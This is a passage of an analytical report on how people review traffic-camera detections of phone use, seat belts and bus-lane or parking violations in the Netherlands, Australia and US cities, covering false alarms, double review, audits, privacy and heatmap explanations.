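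An officer could also make the same mistake, because a hand at the ear covers most of the phone it is holding, including any logo on the back. Officers who insist on seeing the whole phone will let off many drivers who are making a call, but if they accept the posture as sufficient, they will eventually fine someone who was only scratching an itch. They also know that the software has picked this picture out of hundreds. Officers easily reject pictures of wipers and middle fingers, so the false alarms that survive the review are mostly those that also look like a phone to a person.

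The photograph was apparently clear enough to reveal the error, since both Hansen and journalists found it there. But they looked after hearing that the hand was empty, while the officer looked after the software had flagged a phone. Instructing the officer to find the edge of the device before confirming, and to reject the picture if there wasn't one, might have prevented the error. A few more frames would also have helped, because fingers move more when scratching than when holding a phone.

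Hansen objected to the fine and expected to wait up to 26 weeks for a decision. The press reports date from early 2024, while he was waiting, and it is not known whether he won. The wait may have been longer, since Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site, reports that prosecutors often miss the six-month deadline for deciding such objections.

A roadside stop gives the officer evidence that a photograph from an overpass cannot. Rechtbank Zeeland-West-Brabant's *ECLI NL RBZWB 2024 7869* (2024), a district court judgment, concerned a driver whom officers had seen holding a phone and touching its screen. They stopped him and recognized the phone, and the judge saw no reason to doubt their statement. If officers had stopped Hansen, they could at least have asked him where his phone was. A driver photographed by MONOcam first learns of the accusation when the fine arrives in the post.

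### Why a second officer may miss the same error

If the police followed their own procedure, two officers confirmed Hansen's picture. Two officers who each wrongly confirm one false alarm in ten should both confirm only one in a hundred, assuming that all false alarms are equally hard to recognize.

Let *q* be the chance that an officer wrongly confirms a particular false alarm. It is high for a hand at the ear and close to zero for a windscreen wiper. If two equally skilled officers judge each picture without consulting each other, the share of false alarms that both confirm is

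$$P(\text{both confirm}) = \overline{q^2} = (\overline{q})^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q)$$

where the bar means the average over all false alarms and Var(*q*) measures how much the difficulty varies from one picture to the next. The more it varies, the less the second officer helps.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two officers judge each picture without discussing it, and each confirms 10% of false alarms. If every picture is equally difficult, 1% of false alarms are confirmed by both officers. Now suppose that one false alarm in ten looks so much like a phone that each officer confirms it 70% of the time, and that each confirms only about 3.3% of the rest. Each officer still confirms 10% overall, but 5% are now confirmed by both, so five times as many innocent drivers get a fine.

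Utrecht University's *How the Dutch police aim to use algorithms responsibly* describes MONOcam's two checks as independent. But in the procedure that Donatz-Fest observed, the second officer received only pictures that a colleague had already confirmed, and the two sometimes discussed a picture until they agreed. Some officers forwarded doubtful pictures specifically to discuss them. These discussions are a sensible way to learn and develop a common standard, but the second check is a poor second opinion because the second officer already knows the first one's answer.

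The police could have both by asking the second officer to judge first and talk afterwards. They could also mix in some pictures that the first officer had rejected, so that the second officer could no longer assume a colleague had said yes to every picture. The software would then have to keep some rejected pictures for longer, which would reduce drivers' privacy.

### What the police changed

Donatz-Fest lists what the police did in response to the study. Photographs of drivers whom the software has not flagged now disappear from the screen after three seconds, which is long enough to adjust the camera but makes it harder to take a picture of the screen. Officers must acknowledge a warning about misuse when they start the software. Key users are supposed to meet at least four times a year, and at one of these meetings the police reminded them of the KIOSK criteria and the importance of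 double review. The police were also considering more training.

They also set up a MONOcam to find out how many cars have coated windscreens, and which ones. Preliminary results from a small sample suggested that more brands had the coating than Donatz-Fest had expected, which would mean the unfairness is less limited to luxury cars.

Since 28 March 2023 drivers have been able to see their photograph online. Before that, they depended on the goodwill of whichever officer had handled the fine. One officer arranged for a driver to see the picture at a police station in another province, and the driver accepted the fine on the spot. Jarno described pictures over the phone and otherwise told people to file an objection. The image seems to have been enough explanation for the driver at the police station, but Hansen used the online service and came to the opposite conclusion about his fine.

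The changes on the list deal mainly with privacy, consistency and access. None of them measures how often officers confirm a false alarm. Giving officers test pictures with known answers would measure this, especially if some showed drivers who were only scratching their heads.

### MONOcam and the focus camera in 2026

Police were still using MONOcam in 2026, though a second camera has become more important. On thirteen special enforcement days in the south of the country in the first half of the year, they issued 1,233 fines for holding a phone. BredaVandaag's *Dagenlange politiecontroles* (2026) attributes 369 of these fines to MONOcam and 864 to officers looking down into vehicles from a coach.

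The newer device, the *focusflitser* or focus camera, stands at the roadside without an officer and stays there for longer. The prosecution service introduced it in 2025. Fines for holding a device, including those for cyclists, rose from 165,408 in 2024 to 248,020 in 2025, and focus cameras accounted for more than 73,000 of the 2025 total, according to government figures in Westerwolde Actueel's *Meer boetes voor de meeste verkeersovertredingen in 2025* (2026). Hart van Nederland's *Fors meer verkeersboetes, mede door extra controles* (2026) reports 123,930 phone offences for May to August 2026, up from 79,329 in the same months of 2025, and attributes the whole increase to the focus cameras. There were about forty by then, with fifty planned by the end of the year. These figures count only offences that a person has confirmed, so they don't show how many flagged images the reviewers rejected.

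Welingelichte Kringen's *Deze flitser meet je snelheid niet* explains that suspicious photographs from a focus camera go to the CJIB, where an enforcement officer decides whether there was an offence. This resembles the French plan for Rennes. The officer is no longer beside the road, with a live view of the traffic and the weather, and must judge from the pictures alone. The fine for a motorist is now 440 euros.

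The article mentions one officer per photograph, so it is unclear whether the focus camera has kept MONOcam's double review. Dropping the second review would matter even if it is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In the invented example above, a second officer cuts the share of false alarms in which an innocent driver is fined from 10% to 5%.

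## How Australian states review millions of phone and seat-belt images

Auditors in Queensland and Victoria have published how many flagged images reviewers reject, a figure that is missing for the Netherlands. In both states, about 24 of every 25 flags never lead to a fine. Neither audit gives an error rate for the reviewers themselves.

### From a Queensland roadside to a fine

Queensland has used these cameras to fine drivers since November 2021. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024), carried out by the consultancy IIS Partners, describes how the system processes an image. The detector runs on the camera and sends possible offences to the camera supplier. An employee there checks each flagged image and releases those that seem to show an offence. According to the Queensland Audit Office, software crops the photographs for this first check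 to hide irrelevant details and protect people's identities.

Two reviewers at Queensland's revenue office then judge the case with much more information: a set of images of the same incident, the data the camera recorded with them, and the vehicle's registration details. They can also look up seat-belt exemptions. The assessment mentions no detector score, bounding box, heatmap or other explanation of the flag.

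The transport department has also built a tool to blur explicit or sensitive parts of an image, since roadside cameras sometimes photograph nudity or a passenger's underwear. Managers left it switched off because they feared that altered images would make people doubt the evidence. The state's privacy commissioner argued that blurring one part of an image doesn't make it less useful as proof. That seems right for a phone at the driver's ear, but it is less obvious for a passenger's lap belt, because the blur might cover the strap in dispute.

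Queensland law makes the phone decision fairly simple. A driver commits an offence by having a phone in the hand or resting on any part of the body, including the lap, even if the phone is off. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to show that the driver was using it. To issue a fine, an authorized officer must "reasonably believe" that the person committed the offence, whereas a court would require proof beyond reasonable doubt. An officer who is fairly sure but not certain can therefore lawfully issue a fine that might fail in court, and if the driver pays it, no court applies the stricter test.

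New reviewers attend an induction lasting several days, with live demonstrations, practice alongside a colleague, and separate sessions on phones, seat belts and exemptions. Most of the Dutch officers received far less training. In 2022, IIS Partners recommended that the state study the accuracy of its final reviewers' decisions over time, but two years later nobody had done so.

### Why 4% is not the detector's precision

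Of the 208.4 million assessments in 2024, the detector sent 2.7 million, or 1.3%, to human review. The 114,000 fines equal about 4% of those flags, which is different from the share of flags that were correct.

Reviewers may reject a correctly flagged image because the phone is too blurred to prove an offence, the number plate is unreadable, or the driver is exempt from wearing a belt. Precision could therefore be well above 4%. However, the 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew, and some of these may have been false alarms that every reviewer missed.

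Flagged assessments and fines may not correspond one to one either. One photograph can count as two assessments, and the Audit Office does not say how many flagged assessments can lead to a single fine. If the detector sometimes flags the same offence twice, dividing fines by flags makes the detector look worse than it is.

Even so, most of the flags were almost certainly false alarms. About 2.59 million flags did not become fines. If one in ten of those showed a real offence, the detector's precision would be about 14%. For precision to reach 50%, nearly half of them would have to show real offences, which is hard to believe.

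### Reviewers who mostly say no and reviewers who mostly say yes

Gornet and Maxwell worry about officers who see only glaring cases and stop looking. The contractor's staff in Queensland are in nearly the opposite position. They reject about nineteen flags out of twenty, so they are unlikely to assume that a flag is correct. The state has chosen to have this many reviews, which the Audit Office says allow people to check more of the detector's output while its accuracy improves.

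The more likely mistake at this stage is to reject a real violation out of habit, especially since people tend to overlook things they rarely find. This mistake lets an offender go but doesn't fine anyone wrongly. It is also hard to notice, because the company deletes the rejected images and the revenue office never sees them.

The French worry applies better to the revenue office. Its reviewers receive images that a person has already confirmed, and they confirm about five out of six of them. If they know how strict the contractor's staff are, they have more reason to expect each image to show an offence. Queensland has therefore moved the problem of reviewers being too trusting to a later stage, though that stage has two reviewers instead of one.

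The first reviewers have to be very accurate for this to work. The revenue office dropped about 23,000 possible offences, or 0.9% of all the flags that never became fines. Even if all of them were false alarms that the contractor's staff had wrongly passed, the staff's error rate would be low. But there are so many false alarms that an error rate of about 1% is enough for one in six images at the next stage to be a false alarm.

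Suppose those 23,000 were 95% of the false alarms that reached the revenue office. About 1,200 others would then have become fines, roughly 1% of the total. The real figure could be much lower or higher. The state could measure it with test images, and it has plenty to choose from. When IIS Partners examined the revenue office, the office was keeping every image it received, including those it had rejected. The consultancy warned that this invited misuse, so it would be better to keep only a small set of test images with a fixed deletion date.

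### What the Queensland auditors found

The transport department monitors accuracy through weekly audits, which check that the detector's results match human assessments, and quarterly meetings with the contractor. The revenue office also reports problems, which the department passes on. These checks should show whether the detector is getting worse. They are less useful for finding errors that people and software share, because the audits use human judgement as the standard. If a coat hides a belt from both the detector and the reviewer, for example, their assessments will match and the audit won't reveal the error.

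The Audit Office was more critical on ethical risk. The risks it listed for the camera programme included inadequate human involvement, inaccurate image recognition and poor handling of photographs. Since September 2024, state policy has required departments to assess such risks for each AI system, but a year later the transport department had not completed a full assessment. It had relied mainly on privacy assessments, which cover only some of these risks, so it did not know whether it had identified them all. The auditors thought human review supported accuracy and fairness, but they wanted the department to assess how well it worked.

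The department agreed to the recommendations. WhichCar's *Major concern revealed after AI cameras see 114,000 drivers fined*, an article on an Australian motoring site, quotes the transport minister, Brent Mickelberg, as saying that the existing arrangements were "well-positioned to manage ethical risks". The auditors also called them well positioned but said the department still had to confirm that they were effective. The article wrongly claims that the programme bypassed required ethical checks before its launch, because the requirement did not exist until almost three years after the first fines.

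### Victoria's rule that two reviewers must agree

The Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO) examined Victoria's programme, which is similar to that of New South Wales, in *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026). The report covers July 2023 to September 2025, when the cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles. For every 1,000 vehicles, the detector sent 147 images to human review. The contractor, Jenoptik, passed seven of these to the police, who issued six fines.

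| | Queensland, 2024 | Victoria, July 2023 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector's total counts | Assessments | Vehicles |
| Flagged for human review | 1.3% | 14.7% |
| Flags that the contractor passed on | About 5% | About 5% |
| Passed-on cases that became fines | About 83% | About 86% |
| Fines as a share of flags | About 4% | About 4% |

The Victorian detector flags far more than Queensland's, even allowing for the different units, but almost the same share of its flags end in a fine. This may be a coincidence. In both states, though, the contractor's staff reject most of what the software flags and officials confirm most of what is left, so this pattern is not unique to Queensland.

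At Jenoptik, one employee first checks each image, and a team leader makes sure that the camera session was valid, for example that the camera was in the right place. Two employees then judge the image independently, and a team leader decides if they disagree. Staff can send images they are unsure about to the police, who make the final decision in every case.

Victoria's double review is better than the one in the Dutch vans, where the second officer knew that a colleague had already said yes. It isn't perfect, because both Victorian reviewers know that the image has passed a first check. Independent review also does little to prevent mistakes when a wallet looks like a phone to almost everybody.

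Jenoptik and the police also meet to look for patterns in the doubtful images, and Jenoptik uses the police decisions to improve its procedures. Dutch officers had to mark innocent drivers as hits to get this kind of discussion. The police bear the cost and risk if a driver goes to court, so they have a reason to reject weak images.

VAGO concluded that the verification process was working as intended, but its evidence on accuracy is weaker than this suggests because the state does not check all of the contractor's data. The justice department, which runs the programme, measures Jenoptik against 21 performance indicators, including eight on how well the cameras, the detector and the human reviewers perform. For some indicators, the department samples the data itself. For others, it accepts figures from Jenoptik, which has an interest in reporting good results, and VAGO found that the department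 could not be sure these figures were right. The department accepted a recommendation to verify them independently.

The department also could not be certain which version of the detection software was in use until December 2025, when a new version went onto all the cameras. It had approved a change to the detector in March 2024, which Jenoptik tried out on two cameras, but there are no records of what happened after May. This uncertainty would make it hard to answer a driver who asked how the software had contributed to her fine. It also makes it harder to learn from reviewers' rejections, because nobody can tell whether a change in false alarms came from different conditions on the roads or from different software.

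Checking accuracy conflicted with privacy in Victoria too. State rules require an image to be deleted within 24 hours if the detector rejects it and within 30 days if a reviewer does, though images may be kept for up to six months for monitoring. The department broke these limits in 2025, partly because it had kept images to test the detector. It has since deleted them. Six months should be long enough to test reviewers with old images if somebody plans the test in advance.

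### Wallets and sunglasses cases

In *Lawyer warns AI traffic camera errors on the rise* (Varcoe, 2026), the criminal lawyer Avinash Singh says that cameras in his recent cases mistook wallets, glasses cases and battery packs for phones. He defends drivers in such cases for a living and gives no count, so his claim of a "vast number" of false detections is weak evidence. His list of objects is more credible, because Jenoptik itself gave VAGO a picture of a wallet as an example of something that could be mistaken for a phone.

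Singh also says there is no way to confirm that people review the images. The Queensland and Victorian audits count these reviews at each stage, so in those states the doubt should be about how good the reviews are.

Varcoe tells of a colleague's brother who was fined about 400 dollars on the Hume Highway in New South Wales. He looked up the images online and recognized his sunglasses case. He sent the authorities photographs of the case and of the phone holder on his air vent, and they dropped the fine. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that the first reviewer lacked a clear picture of the object and the driver's knowledge of what it was. An explanation of the flag would presumably have pointed to the dark object in his hand, which everyone could already see.

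The state can give reviewers photographs of objects that have caused mistakes before, such as sunglasses cases. These would probably help most with phones on laps, which are also illegal in New South Wales, because an object on a lap has no hand around it to hint at what it is.

In WhichCar's *Aussie drivers warned about ‘precision’ of AI traffic cameras* (2025), another traffic lawyer, Hayder Shkara, says that the quality of the images makes a fine hard to overturn, although some drivers have succeeded when the photograph was ambiguous. This supports the French argument for a large share of cases.

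### Belts in the wrong place

New South Wales began enforcing seat-belt rules with cameras on 1 July 2024. In the first three weeks it issued more than 11,400 penalties, about three-quarters of them for wearing a belt incorrectly, according to the NSW Government's *Seatbelt cameras reveal alarming rate of offences*. NRMA's *most common offences caught on camera nsw* gives a later figure of 88%, taken from the Guardian. Reviewers in New South Wales can usually see a belt and have to decide whether it is in the right place, while the French discussion considers only whether the belt is there.

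The NSW Government's *Buckle up* is fairly precise about where a seat belt must sit. The lap belt must be low and firm across the hips, and the sash must cross the chest and the middle of the shoulder, never passing under the arm. A sash under the arm should be easy to recognize in a good photograph, but a sash a few centimetres from the middle of the shoulder is a matter of degree. Switzer, an Australian commentary site, mentions a woman who argued unsuccessfully that her belt was correctly placed between her shoulder and her collarbone. A heatmap could not have settled the dispute, because both sides could see the strap but disagreed about the rule. Example images of belts that narrowly meet or fail the rule would help reviewers and drivers more.

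A seat belt can also be out of position for only a moment. *‘Prove it’* (Collis, 2026) reports that Paul Ferry was fined in Western Australia after his 85-year-old mother briefly pulled her belt away from her body to speak to children in the back seat. If that account is right, the image was accurate but misleading about the journey, and a police officer at the roadside could have asked what had happened. The NSW Government's *View a camera image of your offence* describes the use of several cameras and an infra-red flash in New South Wales. Using several cameras can reduce problems with glare and hidden straps, but they can't show what happened ten seconds earlier unless they film for that long.

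Medical exemptions aren't visible in an image. *Couple Slapped with $2,200 Penalty in Back-to-Back Seatbelt Fines by AI Cameras* (Leach, 2026) reports on a couple in Western Australia who insisted that a human who pulled them over would never have fined them. According to the available summary, the cameras could not account for valid exemptions, but the summary is too short to show whether the couple had one. Queensland's reviewers can search the records for exemptions. This works better for drivers than for passengers, because a number plate identifies the car and its registered operator, not the passenger. The department therefore keeps the passenger's face visible in the image it sends out, so that the registered operator can identify the passenger and check whether an exemption applies. This means that evidence of a passenger's exemption may arrive only after the fine.

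Switzer points out that temporary injuries are particularly difficult because a driver may have to justify a brief adjustment weeks later, without any documents. Even if the reviewer was careful, a quick way to submit a doctor's letter or an explanation would help these drivers more than another review of the same photograph.

### The proposal to remove human verification

In 2026 WhichCar reported that the transport authority in New South Wales had proposed removing human verification from its phone and seat-belt cameras, so that software would handle everything from the photograph to the penalty notice. The article links the proposal to the state's 2026 road-safety plan and says the authority had not yet put it before the government. No official document is known to confirm the report. In March 2026, an authorized person was still reviewing flagged images, according to Young Witness' *Mobile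 phone and seatbelt detection camera program expanded*.

The only argument for the change in WhichCar's report is that it would streamline the system, but there are others. VAGO describes human review as time-consuming and labour-intensive. The change would also mean that fewer people look at private moments inside cars. Privacy is a real concern, since IIS Partners mentions a case of unauthorized access and disclosure of camera images in Queensland. And if a reviewer confirms everything, removing the review would reduce accuracy only slightly.

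The saving might be small, though. If each of Queensland's 2.7 million first checks took ten seconds, they would take about 7,500 hours a year, or the work of four or five full-time employees. The later reviews cost extra, but the fines brought in more than 137 million dollars.

Critics of the proposal warn of wrongly identified offences, and WhichCar reports that reviewers in New South Wales rejected more than 15% of the seat-belt infringements that the software flagged. The state issued almost 70,000 seat-belt fines in the first seven months of 2025. If those were the 85% that reviewers confirmed, automatic fines would have added about 12,000 more. Some of the additional drivers fined would have been guilty, since reviewers also reject unclear images, but the state could not have proved it.

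The 15% may also understate the problem. It is close to the share that officials reject at the last stage in Queensland and Victoria, after contractors have removed most of the false alarms. If the New South Wales figure also describes a late stage, removing every human check would produce an error rate well above 15%. The state would then have to raise the threshold a lot, which would miss more offenders and do little to prevent errors caused by hidden belts or exemptions. The cameras caught about one driver in 1,200 with a phone in 2025, compared with as many as one in 400 when enforcement began. As offences become rarer, a smaller share of the same detector's flags will be correct.

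The critics compare the proposal to Robodebt, an automated federal scheme for claiming money back from welfare recipients that the Federal Court later found unlawful. The comparison has reached Western Australia, where the state has already withdrawn more than 2,000 of some 53,000 fines. In 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026), published the day before four fixed cameras were due to start issuing fines there, Ross Taylor of the Seatbelt Advocacy Group says the technology penalizes innocent drivers. The comparison is unfair when a photograph clearly shows a phone at someone's ear, because the driver can inspect the image and a court can judge it. It fits better when a driver has to prove, weeks later, that a belt slipped for a moment or that a passenger had a medical reason.

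New South Wales could test the idea without fining anyone automatically. For a year, the software could make a final decision on every image while human reviewers kept checking them, and the state could publish how often the software and the reviewers disagreed, separately for phones, missing belts and misplaced belts. Clear phone images might need only a sample check. Images of misplaced belts would probably need more than that, because so many of those disputes are about where the strap should be.

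## Bus-lane and parking violations that one image cannot settle

A photograph can clearly show a car in a bus lane, but whether the driver broke a rule depends on the signs, the time, where the lane ends and how long the car stood there. The French argument relies on the violation being visible in the picture, but parking violations often aren't. In 2024, cameras on New York City's buses led to about 3,800 mistaken tickets, more than 870 of them for legally parked vehicles, although the city says that a person reviews every ticket.

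### How New York's bus cameras flag a car

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) has cameras on the windscreens of its buses. According to the supplier, Hayden AI, a camera watches the bus lane and an on-board processor analyses the video in real time. The system has to find a car and read its plate, but it also needs a map of the kerb to tell whether the car is in a bus lane, at a bus stop or in an ordinary parking space.

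The MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement*, a page for drivers updated in October 2026, gives the current rules. A car gets a ticket if two buses record it and it has stood for more than five minutes in a bus lane, or more than two and a half minutes at a bus stop or double-parked. Bus lanes operate around the clock unless a sign gives other hours. Drivers may still enter a bus lane to turn right at the next street, to reach a parking space or driveway, or to pick up or drop off a passenger quickly.

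Requiring two buses to record a car before it is ticketed is generous to drivers. If a bus passes every eight minutes, a car that stays for six minutes never gets a ticket, and one that stays for twelve has an even chance of avoiding one. But two sightings don't prove that the car stayed there in between, because the driver could have dropped off a passenger, left, and returned ten minutes later to pick her up.

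The city's transportation department receives the video, images, plate information, location and time stamps, according to the MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement Fines Begin Friday, June 12*. A department employee then reviews the case, with more evidence than the Dutch officer sees on the MONOcam screen but also more to decide.

### A wrong map and a wrong date

George Han received three tickets in one day, and eventually more than ten, for blocking the bus lane on East 79th Street, although he had parked legally. The bus lane has gaps where drivers may park except during street cleaning, and the MTA said nobody had programmed the cameras to exclude these gaps, as NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations* reports.

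The other fault was timing. Drivers are meant to get warnings instead of fines for the first 60 days after cameras start on a new route, and the two routes concerned, the M79 and the Bx35, were still in that period. According to the MTA's breakdown in OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025), about 800 tickets came from a "programming error" by Hayden AI, and about 3,000 went out when drivers should have received warnings.

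Many of those 3,000 drivers may really have been blocking the lane. A reviewer could have watched a perfect video, correctly identified a violation, and still have approved a ticket that the city should not have sent. The reviewer could have caught the mistake only by knowing when fines were due to start.

The two faults also made each other worse. The MTA's spokesman told OPB that the warning period normally serves to find and fix such glitches. On these routes, the glitches led to real fines instead. Han tried to fight his in court without much success, and the apologies came only after he went to a television station.

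The MTA blamed a software misconfiguration, and Hayden AI declined to answer questions from NBC New York about the errors. The part of the software that recognizes cars may well have worked properly, since the cars were where the cameras recorded them. But software that detects cars accurately can still flag hundreds of innocent people if its map shows a bus lane where the street has parking spaces.

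### How the tickets passed human review

New York's transportation department told NBC New York that a person reviews every violation from the city's red-light, speed and bus-lane cameras, more than 40,000 a day. It would not say how many reviewers it has or how they missed the errors. At 30 seconds per violation, the reviews would take about 333 hours a day and require more than forty people working eight hours without a break. If the department has far fewer reviewers than that, haste is a likely explanation for the errors.

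Johnatan Cuji's ticket suggests another. The photograph printed on it showed his car in a legal parking zone, just before the line where the bus lane began. In his case the photograph was enough to show the error, but the reviewer confirmed the flag anyway. Perhaps the reviewer checked the car and the plate but assumed the location was right, much as the Dutch officer William had stopped checking number plates. This is a guess, but the habit would be natural for someone whose files all arrive as bus-lane violations.

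Map errors also recur. Tim Hansen got one fine after scratching his head, whereas a wrongly mapped stretch of kerb can produce a new ticket every time two buses pass a car parked there. Reviewers who judge cases one at a time may never notice the pattern. Sorting tickets by address would show the cluster quickly, and so would an alert when a car gets its third ticket at the same spot.

The bus cameras had issued more than 530,000 violations since 2019, so the 3,800 known errors come to about 0.7% of them. This is a minimum because it counts only the errors that somebody found, all of which were on two routes.

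### Legal parking near a bus stop in Alameda

AC Transit, which runs buses in Alameda, Oakland and nearby California cities, has Hayden AI cameras on 100 buses. When a camera flags a car at a bus stop, trained officers receive a ten-second video, a photograph of the plate, and the time and location, according to Bus-News' *AC Transit Deploys Automated Camera Enforcement in Oakland*. AC Transit's *Automated Camera Bus Stop Enforcement Warnings Start August 7* announced 60 days of warnings, followed by $110 tickets from 7 October 2024.

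Some of the tickets went to people who had parked legally. Alameda Post's *AC Transit AI Cameras Issue Tickets Mistakenly* describes parents who used the kerb near a preschool. Jonathan Quamina had twice parked two car lengths from the bus stop, and another parent had parked nearly a block away. An officer who knew where the stop ended probably would not have approved the other parent's ticket.

The article's author, Jean Chen, got a ticket for a metered space beside another stop, and her case was harder. She admits that the small, grainy photograph made her car look as if it was in the red no-stopping zone. A camera at the front of a bus sees the kerb at a shallow angle, so it is hard to judge whether a car is level with a sign or just past it. Chen used a card statement to show that she had paid the meter, and took her own photograph with a light pole and a peace sign as landmarks. The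 officer could have used the same landmarks if there had been a better picture or a view of the street from another angle.

AC Transit did not tell the paper how many tickets were wrong, and nobody has established whether the software or the officers were mainly at fault. Streetsblog SF's *AC Transit Board Approves Automated Bus Stop Enforcement Program* (2023) reports that the agency had been encouraged by a trial in which the cameras read more than 99% of plates correctly. That figure shows that a ticket will usually reach the owner of the right car, but not whether the car was allowed to be there.

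Several of the preschool parents received warnings or tickets, so signs of the problem may have appeared during the warning period. Perhaps few people complained, because a warning carries no fine. A ticket does, but drivers had 14 days from the date on the notice to contest it, and Quamina had seven days left when his arrived.

### What the reviewer needs besides the car

The errors in both cities, together with the exceptions in the parking rules, suggest the following list.

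| What decides whether the car may be there | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Boundary of the lane or stop | A wide view with the wheels, the painted lines and a fixed landmark |
| Signs | A readable picture of the sign for that stretch of kerb, including any temporary sign |
| Hours | The time of the recording beside the hours on the sign |
| Duration | Both sightings with their times, and whether the car is in exactly the same position |
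| A permitted reason, such as loading or a right turn | Video long enough to show the goods, the passenger or the turn |
| Permit or payment | An up-to-date register, and a view of any paper card behind the windscreen |
| Start of fines | The date on which warnings end on that route |
| Map | The date of the last survey, and any changes to the street since then |

A sharper camera would help with the boundary and the signs, but reviewers would still need records to check the permit, the start date and the age of the map.

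Las Vegas gives its officers many of the items on this list. Its system, from SenSen, reads plates and uses GPS zones to flag vehicles that seem to be breaking a parking rule. It then assembles an "evidence package" with the location and images of the vehicle, the plate and nearby signs. Maria Tamayo-Soto, the city's parking services manager, says in Route Fifty's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions* that officers are trained to judge whether a flag is a valid violation. They can issue the ticket, reduce it to a warning or dismiss it. They may also have to visit the scene and take more pictures, because the software cannot fully interpret temporary signs, unusual conditions or exceptions.

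The pictures of signs are the most useful part of this package. On East 79th Street, a parking sign next to Han's car would have contradicted the flag. Tamayo-Soto says the city has received no complaints about the technology. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because she manages the programme and gives no error rate.

### Would an explanation have exposed the errors?

In Han's case, a heatmap would presumably have highlighted his car, and a bounding box would have enclosed it. Both would have been correct, but they would have shown the reviewer only that the detector had found a car, which was never in dispute. They might also have made the reviewer more confident about a wrong ticket.

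An explanation of the rule and the data would have been more useful. It could be one line under the video, such as "bus lane, in force 24 hours, kerb map last checked in March, fines on this route from 1 October" (the dates are invented). A reviewer would then know at once to reject a recording from September.

Even this works only if the reviewer can compare it with something else. If the line took its start date from the same wrong setting that caused the fines, it would have repeated the error. A reviewer who saw only the map would have found a bus lane at Han's parking space and agreed with the flag. The start date therefore has to come from the city's own calendar, and the map has to appear beside a picture of the signs and road markings.

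Gornet and Maxwell are therefore right that reviewers gain little from an explanation of the pixels, but reviewers need more than the picture to judge a parking violation. A kerb map is much easier to explain than a neural network. Anyone can read it, and a person with a camera can check it against the street. Seeing the map would also help drivers, since Han could have pointed out the wrong entry once instead of contesting each ticket.

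### The Dutch estimate that one parking fine in ten is wrong

New York and Alameda have not published error rates for their reviewers, but the Netherlands has an estimate for a similar system. At least forty Dutch municipalities use scan cars, which drive past parked cars, read their plates and look them up in a national register of permits and payments. If a plate has no entry, a reviewer receives the photographs and the plate number. *Inzet van scanauto’s voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, estimates that more than 10% of the three to five million fines issued this way each year are wrong, despite the human review.

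The estimate rests on figures from nine municipalities, where about 10% of all fines are cancelled after drivers object. The authority expects the true share of wrong fines to be higher because some people who receive one never object, but a few municipalities also count fines that they cancelled for other reasons. The study does not show that scan cars do worse than wardens on foot. It states that the data are too incomplete for that comparison, yet its conclusion claims a sharp rise in the share of wrong fines.

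The authority's worked example shows how such a system can look almost perfect when errors are counted per scan. Out of 1,000 scans, 11 lead to a fine, two drivers object and one of them wins. Suppose one more driver was wrongly fined but didn't object. Then only 0.2% of the scans led to a wrong fine, but two of the 11 fines, or 18%, were wrong. (The authority gives 15%, presumably from unrounded figures.) The authority recommends that municipalities track the percentage of fines that are wrong and check a random sample of uncontested fines.

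Reviewers at a desk often can't see that a driver is unloading or waiting for a passenger. They may also miss a disabled person's parking card. The card belongs to the person, not the car, so a plate search may not find it, and the photograph may not show it behind the windscreen. The study cites a local broadcaster's report that reviewers judge dozens of images a minute, which leaves at most two or three seconds for each, hardly enough time to look for a card.

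Some municipalities show reviewers the colour and model registered for the plate, so they can spot a misread number when the car in the image doesn't match. Others send a warden to look at the car, either every time or only when the reviewer is in doubt. A "night run" repeats the register search after a few hours, in case the payment system was down when the scan car passed. This simple check of the data behind a flag doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention.

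Several municipalities also limit repeated fines, for instance to one a day, or alert an employee at the third fine. One resident received nine wrong fines and a wheel clamp because the municipality had not properly saved a new number plate. A limit could have prevented most of the fines after the first.

### What the agencies and lawmakers changed

The MTA cancelled all 3,800 tickets, promised refunds, and said it had fixed the kerb map and the timing of the warnings. These repairs deal with the known faults, but neither NBC New York nor OPB reports any change to the human review that let the tickets through. By October 2026 the cameras were active on 76 routes, each with its own signs and start date.

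Chen contested her ticket at a county sheriff's office in Oakland, where the man at the counter told her that it would probably be dismissed and that "they still need to work out the bugs". AC Transit told KTVU (*AI cameras catch illegally parked cars*) that it destroys footage within 15 days if officers find no violation. This may make the bugs hard to find later because, as with MONOcam, the deleted cases are the ones that would show repeated errors, in this case flagging the same legal parking spaces.

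New York State responded differently to missing evidence in a related programme, which fines drivers for passing a stopped school bus. An appeals court overturned one such ticket for lack of evidence, Newsday reports, and Suffolk County paused the prosecution of more than 9,000 others. State lawmakers then amended the law so that courts presume a stopped school bus is picking up or dropping off students, but the county still dismissed more than 8,000 tickets. The presumption makes tickets easier for the county to defend but gives the reviewer no new information. If a bus has stopped for another reason, the driver now has to prove it, probably with less footage than the county has.

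## What heatmaps, boxes, counterfactuals and written reasons tell a reviewer

A reviewer who doubts a bus-lane flag can compare the picture of the street with the kerb map. A phone-use flag has no similar reference, so researchers have proposed aids that show how the detector arrived at its score. Suppose a roadside camera photographs a driver with one hand at the side of the head, and the detector flags the picture for phone use with a score of 0.94. The fingers hide most of whatever the hand may be holding. The reviewer can already see the hand and has to decide whether there is a phone in it.

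### Covering part of the picture

One way to make a heatmap is to cover a small patch of the picture, run the detector again and record how far the score falls. Software repeats this for patches all over the picture and colours each place by the size of the fall. If *s(x)* is the score for picture *x*, and *x_r* is the same picture with the patch at position *r* covered, the value at *r* is

$$H(r) = s(x) - s(x_r)$$

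In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs to find out whether a network recognized objects or only their surroundings. This method is called occlusion. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the most probable answer became "tennis ball" because the picture also contained a ball.

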